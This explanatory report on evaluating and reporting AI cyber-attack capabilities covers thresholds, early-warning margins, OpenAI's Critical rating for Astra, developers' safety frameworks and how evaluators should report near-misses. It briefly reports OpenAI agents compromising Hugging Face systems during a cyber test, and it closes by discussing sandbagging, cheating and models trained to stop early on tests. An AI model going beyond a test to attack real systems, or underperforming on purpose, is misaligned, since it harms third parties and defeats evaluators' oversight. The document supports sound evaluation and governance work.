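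Outside the laboratory, the cry-wolf effect is harder to find. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. The needless evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. Fear of a cry-wolf effect is therefore a poor reason to withhold a well-founded warning.

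Probabilities can also make people too relaxed. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, where salting was worthwhile at a 17% chance of freezing or more, people who saw a probability between 17% and 23% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. The probability was accurate, but it sounded low, and few participants compared it with the costs. An official who reads that a model has a 20% chance of completing an attack within six months could make the same mistake, unless the report also includes rough estimates of the damage the attack would do and the cost of preparing for it.

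## Capability thresholds and warnings before they are crossed

Evidence about a model's abilities comes in degrees, but a developer has only a few options for acting on it, such as releasing the model, limiting access or holding it back. Many developers therefore publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will handle severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, and link test results to decisions about development and release.

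A developer or government that has said it will act at a capability threshold can also set a lower early-warning level, at which it starts to prepare. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin, which has to be large enough to cover measurement errors and any progress models make before the safeguards are ready.

Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place by the time its models reach a time horizon of 16 hours. It tests every three months and needs two months to build the safeguards. If its models pass the early-warning level just after a test, five months will go by before the safeguards are ready. For a threshold T, with m months between tests, p months of preparation and a doubling time of d months, the early-warning level can be no higher than

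T / 2^((m + p)/d).

The developer would have to set the warning level at 7.7 hours if it used AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, or at 10.4 hours if it used AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months. Allowing for a model that reaches twice the trend would lower the 7.7-hour level to 3.8 hours. The right margin therefore depends on a forecast of progress, and AISI had to revise its own forecasts upwards several times in 2026.

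### How OpenAI's Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber security. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

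- **Exploits:** without human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
- **Whole attacks:** given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

The condition on whole attacks resembles a milestone for the first end-to-end completion. The condition on exploits is closer to a count, but OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many" or how well protected a system must be to qualify as "hardened."

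OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of internal tests. It tightened security around Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and said government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

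OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the threshold as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking the ExploitGym test, compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. It later described the pause as a response to the incident. The threshold's clearest direct effect was that OpenAI extended its monitoring on 7 August from Astra's training and tests to all its work with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

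On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. OpenAI worried that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect answers it had seen in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

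All this evidence concerns exploits. OpenAI did not cite a completed attack on a whole network, and AISI's results on Zero Energy came three months later, so the rating did not depend on a first solve on a cyber range. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is debatable, but OpenAI made that judgement itself and chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI released the model even though it had crossed the threshold, because it judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. The release came on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The evidence on safeguards was also a matter of degree. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for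 Sol, and OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough when combined with its other protections.

### The biology notice of June 2025

OpenAI said the August notice applied the same principle it had followed a year earlier. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's models at the time, including o3, were still below the threshold.

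The biology notice was a forecast about future models, and it gave outsiders a chance to prepare before any model had reached the threshold. But it included no date or probability, so nobody could later say whether the forecast was good. The cyber notice described what one particular model could already do, so it was much more specific, but it came much later relative to the danger.

OpenAI also had some earlier indication of cyber risk, since it had first treated a model as High in February 2026. That rating showed that its models had passed a lower threshold, but not how far they were from the next one.

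### "Approaching", "cannot rule out" and "has reached"

Saying that a model is "approaching" a threshold means that the model is below it now, but that it or a successor may soon reach it. "Has reached" means that the evidence is sufficient to conclude that the model meets the threshold's definition. "Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is compatible with the model either meeting the definition or not meeting it. This does not imply that the model is just below the threshold or that it probably meets the definition.

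To illustrate the difference, suppose a model crosses the threshold if its true completion rate on some task is at least 50%, and the evaluator uses a 95% confidence interval. The table shows how many completions would support each conclusion.

| Runs | Below the threshold | Cannot rule it out | Has reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no possible result | 0 to 5 | no possible result |
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 or 10 |
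| 100 | 0 to 39 | 40 to 60 | 61 to 100 |

Five runs are too few to confirm or rule out that a model has reached the threshold, even if they all succeed or all fail. If a framework requires safeguards only once a model has demonstrably reached the threshold, a developer can avoid them by testing very little. If it requires safeguards whenever the developer can't rule the threshold out, testing too little triggers them. This gives the developer a reason to test properly, but more models will get safeguards they turn out not to need.

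Developers are finding it harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. To decide whether a report is due, Anthropic has to judge only whether a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is easier than judging whether it can automate research.

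### What the rules require when a model comes close

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union all have rules for models near a threshold, but the rules differ in how much they specify in advance.

| | Cyber threshold | Early warning | When a model comes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | No fixed level | Publish a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
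| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | An alert threshold slightly below the main one | Assess how close it is and how risky, then form a response plan |
| EU code of practice | Tiers that each developer defines | A safety margin and estimated dates for reaching new tiers | Act before proceeding if the risk will foreseeably soon be unacceptable |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit early-warning levels. Its main thresholds are called critical capability levels. Each has an alert threshold just below it, meant to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. The response plan usually involves safeguards, but it may include resetting the alert threshold if the model still seems far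 from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The framework does not publish the alert thresholds or commit Google DeepMind to a public notice when a model crosses one.

The framework also has tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, not early warnings. Google DeepMind has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for risks from AI research and misalignment, but not for cyber attacks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

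Anthropic has moved away from fixed margins. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between current models and a threshold. The company later admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and it dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine the right size. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead allowed release under ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

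The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It relies mainly on risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible, but sets none.

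The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter normally have to divide each severe risk, including cyber attack, into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Their safety margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

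The code is stricter about forecasting than the companies' frameworks, and a dated estimate is much easier to check than OpenAI's biology notice. However, developers submit their estimates to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see them. Developers also define their own tiers, so two companies could put very different abilities in the same tier.

### Choosing a measure for the line

A threshold needs a measure that reflects the danger and cannot easily be worked around by developers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of its training) and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

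Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, one being that it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern that such a limit would also push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

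Loss may be more useful for deciding when to test a model than for choosing its safeguards. It is a continuous measure that developers can track, so an unexpected improvement could prompt early cyber tests. But it cannot show whether a model can break into a network, so developers would still need the results of those tests to choose safeguards.

### Bright lines and their critics

A bright line is a threshold clear enough that outsiders can tell whether a model has crossed it. The argument for bright lines is that a commitment to act when a model becomes dangerous constrains a company only if others can check whether it has acted. Graded evidence makes checking difficult because someone who wants to release a model can usually find a reason why completing 22 of 32 steps is not yet dangerous. The people interpreting the evidence often work for the company that would profit from the release.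 If the company has agreed beforehand on what counts as crossing the line, it has less room to make excuses.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, apply similar reasoning to limits on the computation that companies use to improve AI. They want a rule that reasonable experts would mostly agree on and that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their activities. They would rather the rule restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

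Anthropic's threshold for automated research is hard to check because it depends on judgement. One way to cross it is for the rate of progress in AI capabilities to double, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AP (2026) reported METR's analysis as showing that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That does not necessarily meet the threshold, because Anthropic's definition compares progress in capabilities with what Anthropic would expect, and with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. An outsider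 would struggle to make those comparisons from the published evidence.

Clear commitments can also fail because the company changes them. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

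Flexible rules don't always lead to inaction. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, although Anthropic has no cyber threshold. But because no threshold required the delay, outsiders would have had little basis for complaint if Anthropic had not waited.

A bright line tied to the first completion of a task can be easy to check but come too late to be much use, because it gives no warning. People learn that a model has crossed it only after the model exists, when the developer's staff may already be using it. If the line had been completion of Zero Energy, people would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail and then GPT-6 Astra succeed in every completed run.

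Supporters can reply that the threshold can be set before completion. A developer could promise to act when half of a model's runs reach the last section of a network, or when its time horizon comes within a stated margin of the dangerous level. Both conditions are as easy to check as a first solve. But they produce more false alarms, and how many more depends on how accurate the tests are.

Suppose an evaluator's estimates of a time horizon have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The table shows how a wider margin affects two models, one exactly at the threshold and one a full doubling below it.

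| Safety margin | Chance of no alert for the model at the threshold | Chance of an alert for the model one doubling below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% |
| Half a doubling | 16% | 16% |
| One doubling | 2% | 50% |

Some of the alerts in the last column would still be useful. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model one doubling below the threshold is that far behind it, which may be about as much notice as a developer needs. More accurate tests would reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the line reduces one and increases the other.

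The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the developer has promised to do in response. Delaying a release by six months is expensive, but running more tests or adding monitoring costs much less. A developer can therefore accept an early-warning level that often gives false alarms if crossing it triggers only inexpensive precautions, and can reserve delays for the threshold itself. Frequent false alarms may still reduce trust somewhat, as they did in the icy-road experiments.

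Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer on the grounds that nobody could say how large a buffer should be. That is a good objection to the sixfold figure but a weaker one to having any margin, because a margin is partly meant to cover uncertainty about how close a model is to a threshold. Setting an early-warning level is harder for a task with a late bottleneck step, because no margin measured in steps would reliably give enough time. The warning level would have to track the skill needed for that step separately.

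Google DeepMind's power to reset its alert thresholds is a reasonable way to deal with false alarms, since a threshold that harmless models keep triggering is too low. But the same power would let a company raise the threshold whenever a model reached it. Outsiders could tell a justified change from an evasive one only if the company disclosed each alert, each change to the threshold and the evidence for the change.

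## How to report a result that falls short of completion

When a model doesn't complete a dangerous task, the people who have to respond mostly want to know how soon some model will, and who will be able to use it. They can't learn either from "the model failed", and "the model passed 16 of 32 steps" is only slightly more useful. Evaluators are still working out common standards for such reports. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities, and in July 2026 an international network of evaluators met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice.

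### What to include

The first line should give the number of completions, the number of runs and an interval for the true completion rate. An observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 31% after ten runs, but only up to about 0.4% after a thousand.

A dated probability that a model will complete the task should come next, because it comes closest to answering "how soon?" The event has to be specific enough for everyone to agree later on whether it happened. For example, the evaluator could estimate the chance that by 30 September at least one model will complete the task in at least one of ten runs, each with 100 million tokens. The evaluator should also say how many models it expects to test, since testing more makes a completion more likely. Evaluators can score a forecast like this afterwards. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*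 (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but that expectation had no date, so evaluators can't score it in the same way.

The evaluator should then list how many steps each run passed, which takes one line for ten runs. An average of 16 could come from ten runs that all stop after step 16, or from five that stop after step 2 and five that stop after step 30. AISI's charts add the lowest and highest runs, but one run at 2, one at 30 and eight at 16 would still have the same average, lowest and highest values as five runs at 2 and five at 30.

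For each run, the report should name the stage where the model stopped and the likely reason, because the reason indicates whether more tokens, better software or a new skill would get it further. A step count shows neither the reason nor the differences between steps. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that the later steps of The Last Ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that passes 16 of the 32 steps has probably done less than half the work.

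Finding the reason means reading very long records of what the agent did. AISI has released software for this, including Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

The report should also give the average number of steps completed at several token budgets, so readers can see whether the model was still advancing when it ran out of tokens. It should chart these averages alongside those of earlier models, with each model's release date and number of runs. On AISI's April chart, a dashed line at 10 million tokens marks where the number of runs falls for several models, so small differences beyond it mean little.

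Test conditions are easiest to use when the evaluator sorts them by whether they can make a result overstate or understate the danger. On The Last Ones, a completion can overstate the danger to a well-defended company because the test has no defenders, while a failure can understate the danger from a determined attacker because the test caps tokens. If both conditions appear in a single list of limitations, readers may think they cancel out.

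Readers are also more likely to learn the test conditions if a report states them next to the result. AISI opened its report on Zero Energy with the completions and immediately explained that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The one-line summary of Constantin's article kept that qualification.

### The wording of two real reports

AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview gave the first solve and the number of completions in one sentence, and the average step counts of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next two. The Decoder's article kept these facts together in the same order. AISI's introduction also called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. This context would have made readers somewhat less likely to think the danger had appeared suddenly.

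UK AISI and CAISI's report on Kimi K3 puts the model's shortfall before its one completion. The first finding is that the model "performs significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". The summary point on The Last Ones compares Kimi K3's average of 17 steps with the American models' 28.5 and does not mention a completion. The report gives the one completion in ten runs in its second-to-last paragraph, then concludes that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems.

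The opening is accurate, since even on completions alone Kimi K3 was significantly behind both the American model with six completions (Fisher's exact test, one-sided p = 0.029) and the one with seven. But the opening only compares Kimi K3 with other models, and a company with a weak network needs to know whether the attack works at all.

All four models that had previously finished The Last Ones were closed, so Kimi K3 seems to have been the first open-weight model to finish it. Earlier in July, AISI had cautioned that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's completion partly answered that question. Moonshot AI, its developer, released the model 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and planned to publish the weights within another 11 days. UK AISI and CAISI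 found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. They put this finding among their opening points and the completion near the end, leaving readers to connect the two.

It would have been better to report first that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the strongest American models. The next sentence could have given the averages of 17 and 28.5 steps. This wording still shows the gap and is hardly any longer.

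News outlets emphasized different parts of the findings. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that they challenged Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese open-source AI. The Decoder also started with the gap between Kimi K3 and its US rivals. It reported the completion under a subheading that said Kimi K3 got halfway through the attack, which was true of the average but not of the run that finished. TechInformed reported the completion in its first paragraph and explained later that it did not show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack corporate networks. People who read only the opening of Shen's article could easily disagree with people who read only the opening of TechInformed's about whether the result was reassuring.

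UK AISI and CAISI updated their report on 12 August without saying what they had changed. The Decoder had already reported the completion in July and quoted the conclusion about weakly defended systems, so the completion was not added in August. The August version states that solves of The Last Ones "are no longer exclusive to a small set of models", whereas The Decoder wrote in July that only a small group could solve it. The institutes may have revised their wording, or The Decoder may have used its own. Officials might already have acted on the first version, so evaluators should list each change with its date and reason.

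The next table compares what the two reports give for The Last Ones.

| Item | AISI on Mythos Preview, April | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Completions out of runs | 3 of 10, at the start of the range results | 1 of 10, near the end |
| Interval for the completion rate | No | No |
| Steps passed by each run | Average, with lowest and highest on a chart | Average only |
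| Where runs stopped, and why | No | No |
| Performance against token budget | Chart up to 100 million tokens | Only the 100-million-token limit |
| Other models | Eight on the same chart | GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models |
| Test conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Dated probability | No | No |

AISI reported where Mythos Preview got stuck on its other range, Cooling Tower. The same information would have been useful for the seven runs that did not finish The Last Ones.

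### A worked report on Claude Opus 4.6

AISI's public warnings before the first solve were less specific. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice AISI published shortly before the April report, describes AI agents as "making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios". AISI had also published the research behind that phrase, but the phrase itself contains no number or date that an official could plan around.

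The following hypothetical report shows what AISI could have issued on 31 March 2026 if it had finished its ten runs of Opus 4.6 by then and did not yet know how Mythos Preview would perform. "Not published" marks details missing from AISI's April report.

> **Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, 31 March 2026**
>
> Claude Opus 4.6 completed this simulated attack on a corporate network in 0 of 10 runs, so the 95% interval for its true completion rate is 0% to 31%. Five other recent models made 30 runs with the same token limit, and none finished. AISI estimates a 30% chance that a model will finish at least one run in ten by 30 June 2026, and a 50% chance by 30 September. Other reasonable assumptions give 4% to 63% for June and 12% to 77% for September. Opus 4.6 passed 16 of 32 steps on average, the most of any model so far. Each run had up to 100 million tokens and cost about $85. Models were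 still making progress at the largest token limits, so more tokens would probably help. Averages at smaller limits appear on a chart, without figures. The steps passed in each run, where and why most runs stopped, and whether safeguards were on have not been published. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks has fallen from 8 months to 4.7 months (internal until May 2026). The test was easier than a real attack because the model started inside the network, a route to the goal existed and nobody defended it, though the token limit and simple scaffold made it harder. A completion would show that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. Organisations with such networks should install security updates and tighten access controls now.

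The two probabilities come from a rough calculation. Nobody knew Opus 4.6's true completion rate, so the calculation starts with rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, any of which could easily produce ten failures in ten runs. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work, and time horizons grow by a factor of G, a completion rate of c becomes c^(1/G). The table shows the chance that a later model on the same trend would finish at least one of ten runs.

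| Completion rate of Opus 4.6 | After 3 months, doubling every 8 months | After 3 months, doubling every 4.7 months | After 6 months, doubling every 8 months | After 6 months, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 11% | 15% | 45% |
| 1% | 25% | 41% | 49% | 80% |
| 5% | 65% | 79% | 84% | 97% |

If every case is weighted equally, the chance of completion is 38% after three months and 62% after six. A bottleneck late in the task could still block every model, however fast the models improved at the other steps. Allowing a one-in-five chance of such a bottleneck lowers the figures to 30% and 49%, and the report rounds the second to 50%.

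Both doubling times come from AISI, which made the faster estimate internally in February and published it in May. Someone who knew only the slower one would have calculated 25% for June and 40% for September, compared with 35% and 59% using only the faster one.

The calculation is also weak because it assumes a constant failure rate. Under the declining rate that Ord reported in February 2026, a doubling time of 4.7 months would give almost the same results as the 8-month columns. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one new model, and AISI was likely to test several.

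Mythos Preview finished three runs within weeks. One outcome can't show that 50% was the right number for September, and anyone who chooses the weights now already knows what happened. But the report would have been useful even if the true chance had been 20% or 70%. An official who read it in March could have started on inexpensive precautions and would have had less reason to see the April result as a sudden break.

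The missing details would have helped most with the forecast. If nine of the ten runs had stopped at the same step, the estimated chance of a barrier should have been higher than one in five, and evaluators could have tested that step separately. If the runs had stopped at many different steps, general improvement would have been more likely to produce a completion.

### Objections to reporting near-misses

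If AISI issued a report like this for every model, officials might soon stop reading them. The best answer is for an evaluator to use the same short form for every model and issue a warning only when the probability passes a level fixed beforehand. It should also publish a record of its past forecasts. If it gives each of 12 unrelated events a 30% chance, it should expect eight or nine not to happen, and readers who can see the whole record are less likely to treat those as false alarms. This approach works less well when progress is fast. In 2026 an evaluator could have had good reason to issue warnings every few weeks, and officials would still have had to decide which ones to act on first.

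A probability expresses uncertainty, so evaluators can give one without claiming to know when AI will reach a milestone. Some may still be reluctant, because a percentage can look more exact than it is. In May, AISI wrote that its evidence did not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold". But AISI already publishes doubling times, and readers will extrapolate from them with less knowledge of the tests than AISI has. A probability is also at least as honest as a word like "soon", and readers can check it later against what happened.

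The objection still has force because people will repeat the number without its range, and because parts of the calculation are guesses. If the chance of a lasting barrier were one in two instead of one in five, the estimate for September would fall from 49% to 31%. Evaluators could ask several forecasters to work independently and publish all their answers, which would at least show how much they disagree.

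A detailed report might help attackers by showing them which model to use and where it needs human help. This risk seems small when the report describes where a model stopped on an artificial network, since a particular step of The Last Ones corresponds to little on a real company's network. The evaluator can name the stage in general terms and give the details privately to the developer and the government. UK AISI and CAISI have already published that Kimi K3's safeguards don't prevent it from attempting attacks, which is more useful to an attacker than the stopping points but which defenders also needed to know.

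This reply doesn't work for methods that improve a model's performance. An instruction or piece of software that turns failed runs into completions would probably also work outside the test, so an evaluator may have to report its effect without describing it. Outsiders then can't check the result, as with the American government's classified threshold.

Developers may object for commercial reasons. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary, so a company that dislikes a report on how close its model came to completing an attack could offer less access next time or press for softer wording. An evaluator can protect itself by agreeing on the report's contents before testing and using the same form for every developer, which makes omissions easy to see. Some developers may accept this readily, since OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out a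 Critical rating for Astra.

However, a standard form does not give evaluators a right to access a model, and their access affects how much they can test. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they published four days before the planned release of its weights. Once a model's weights are public, evaluators can test it without the developer's cooperation, but by then attackers can use it too.

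Developers can manipulate any score that affects what they are allowed to do. A company could train its model to stop early on anything that resembles a test in order to avoid restrictions, or train it on tasks much like the cyber range in order to sell security products. Step counts are easier to inflate than completions because a model can collect the easy steps without getting any closer to the goal. Models can also distort results by cheating, even if the developer does nothing wrong. Evaluators can reduce these problems by keeping their ranges private and reading the run records. They can also compare completions, stopping points and the response to larger budgets, which are harder to fake all at once.

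Those precautions are weakest against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If a model always stopped at the same step, its record would be consistent, and an evaluator could easily mistake the sandbagging for a missing skill. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. An evaluator that suspects sandbagging should report the low score with the results of those checks, and give less weight to a failure than to a success.
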